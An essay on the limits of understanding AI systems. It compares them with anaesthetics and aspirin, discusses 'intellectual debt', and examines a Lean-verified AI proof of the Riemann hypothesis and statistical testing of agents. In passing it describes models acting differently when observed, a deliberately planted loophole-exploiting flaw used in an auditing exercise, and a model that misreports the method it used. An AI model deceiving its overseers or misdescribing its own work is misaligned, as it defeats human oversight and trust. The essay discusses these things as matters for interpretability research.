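Hill is right that no step of the arithmetic is hidden. The warning about human concepts is also useful, but the search for them has gone better than Hill expected. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a part of an image network that identifies cars partly by detecting wheels underneath. In language models, though, most single neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, and researchers had to look for combinations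 of neurons to find clearer concepts.

### Whether this ignorance is unprecedented

Amodei's claim that developers' lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is wrong if taken literally. When he wrote it, surgeons had relied on anaesthetics for more than 170 years without a full understanding of how they work, and people took aspirin for 72 years before Vane discovered how it works. Amodei says in a footnote that we understand many systems in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and brain development.

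He could reply that most of these are not machines, and that the unexplained part of anaesthesia is the patient's brain, which nobody designed. A language model, by contrast, is entirely man-made. But modern wheat is also man-made, in a sense. A commenter on the forum post groups trained networks with crop varieties and most drugs, as things people have produced but can't easily explain. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They chose which plants to keep, much as developers choose data and a training rule, and neither group specified the details of what resulted. Amodei makes the same comparison when he likens training a model to growing a plant.

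Another commenter objects that people are comfortable with many things they don't understand in detail, such as the weather and the flow of gas inside a rocket's exhaust. Engineers can't redirect the exhaust at will once the rocket has fired, but they can change the rocket. Likewise, developers can predict that a model won't be good at chess unless its training data contains a lot of chess. This is a good objection to the claim that nobody has any idea how AI systems work. It is less reassuring about unexpected behaviour, because developers can choose data to prevent only the problems they have thought of.

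Some features of the AI case seem new. Researchers studying anaesthesia can't record everything that happens in a patient's brain, but developers can record every number in a model and rerun any computation, and they still can't explain most of what it does. A model also does far more things than a drug, so there is much more behaviour to explain. Ether works the same way whether or not doctors are watching, but Amodei worries that a model might act differently when observed. He compares questioning a deceptive model to asking people whether they are terrorists.

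Researchers have made some progress in looking inside AI models. By the time of Amodei's essay, they had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make that about 3% of the total at most. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using tools for looking inside the model. By 2026, research that Dehaene and Naccache discuss had found something like a global workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model.

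These are explanations of particular mechanisms, and nobody has a complete account of how any leading model produces its answers. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and he thought a dependable "MRI for AI" was likely within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). That would be much faster than progress on explaining ether, but the models that researchers have to explain keep changing.

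### Intellectual debt

In 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain wrote that we build up "intellectual debt" when we use answers before we know why they are right. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, and researchers had explained much of how it works by 1971. Like financial debt, intellectual debt can be worth taking on. If doctors had refused to use ether until someone could explain it, surgeons would have operated on conscious patients for many more decades.

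Such debts are not new. Zittrain thought they used to be confined mostly to a few fields suited to trial and error, such as medicine, and that machine learning would spread them much more widely. He worried most about debts combining. A hospital can watch what one unexplained drug does to its patients. But if one unexplained system sets prices, another orders stock in response and a third lends money based on the orders, an error in the first can spread through the others without anyone being able to trace it. Zittrain used the price of *The Making of a Fly* as a warning. Eisen could explain that price because each seller's rule was a single multiplication. This would have been much harder if each price had come from a large neural network.

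### A proof that nobody yet fully grasps

Mathematics acquired a very large intellectual debt in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, where the real part is ½. This tightly controls how far the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, can stray from a smooth estimate called $\mathrm{li}(x)$. For every $x$ from 2,657 upwards,

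$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by less than 1.1 million.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It had no accompanying paper and consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds.

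1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, in case one of them had a bug.

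On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed all his checks.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who thought that Alpöge's outline of the argument read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge guided the work but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. He put this one last and expected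 digestion to take some time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years to distil the ideas.

Mathematicians understand some parts of the argument better than others. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages, roughly as follows.

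1. A difficult estimate shows that a certain sum over primes can't rise much above $\sqrt{x}$ anywhere in some long stretches of numbers. There are such stretches as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would force the sum above that limit, so no such zero exists.
3. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side. So there are none on the left either.

The second and third stages use well-understood methods, but people are still struggling with the first. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation that also leaves an arithmetic bound unproved. Knowledge of the proof is partly scattered among experts in the many areas of number theory it draws on, and partly missing, since nobody has yet explained readably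 how it all yields the estimate.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede had described this situation in *After Math* (2026) two months earlier, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another famous problem. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a huge logical proof without grasping its main ideas. They call a result without an intelligible proof an answer, but not yet a solution. This reasonably describes what mathematicians still want, but it doesn't make the truth of the hypothesis any less certain.

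Another proof released the same day shows that a readable argument can still be unreliable. As Torres recounts, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians had more reason to trust Claude's proof, even though they couldn't follow it.

A readable explanation that accompanies a machine's proof may not show how the proof works. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result did not correspond to the written proof released with it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and described another.

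This gap in understanding may not last long, because language models, unlike ether, can help people explain how they work. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems.

### Judging a machine that its makers can't explain

People can rely on the Riemann proof without trusting Claude, Anthropic or Alpöge, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checks. Relying on it is therefore better justified than most everyday reliance on experts. But such checks are possible only because mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted to prove before they had a proof. Nobody can write such a statement for "look after the hospital's vaccines". The Lean check also covers only the proof, not the system that found it. Claude could have made many mistakes while looking for the proof without doing any harm, since Lean would have rejected them, but if an agent switches off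 the wrong refrigerator, a later check can't undo the damage.

For most uses of AI, then, the evidence has to come largely from behaviour. Suppose a developer tests an agent $n$ times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 successes in a row, the agent could still plausibly fail once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an agent making ten million decisions a day would fail 10,000 times a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Amodei worries that deception could violate the second condition, so he wants to look inside models as well as test them.

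Ether today is the same substance that Morton used, so doctors can draw on 180 years of experience to predict its effects. But a company may replace a language model after a few months, and some of what people learned about the old one may not apply to the new one.

When no expert fully understands a technology, its maker's claims about it are less conclusive. A refrigerator engineer can work out from the insulation that a cabinet will stay cold for four hours without power. A developer who says that an AI agent will always raise the alarm in a power cut is mostly reporting test results, and an outsider who runs better tests may know more. Developers still know things that outsiders don't, such as what was in the training data and what went wrong in earlier versions.

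Two developers who know how a model was trained may still disagree about whether it understands refrigerators. One may say it can't because it only predicts text, and the other that it obviously does. Neither can derive the answer from how the model was trained, so the model's answers to new what-if questions about refrigerators are better evidence than either opinion.
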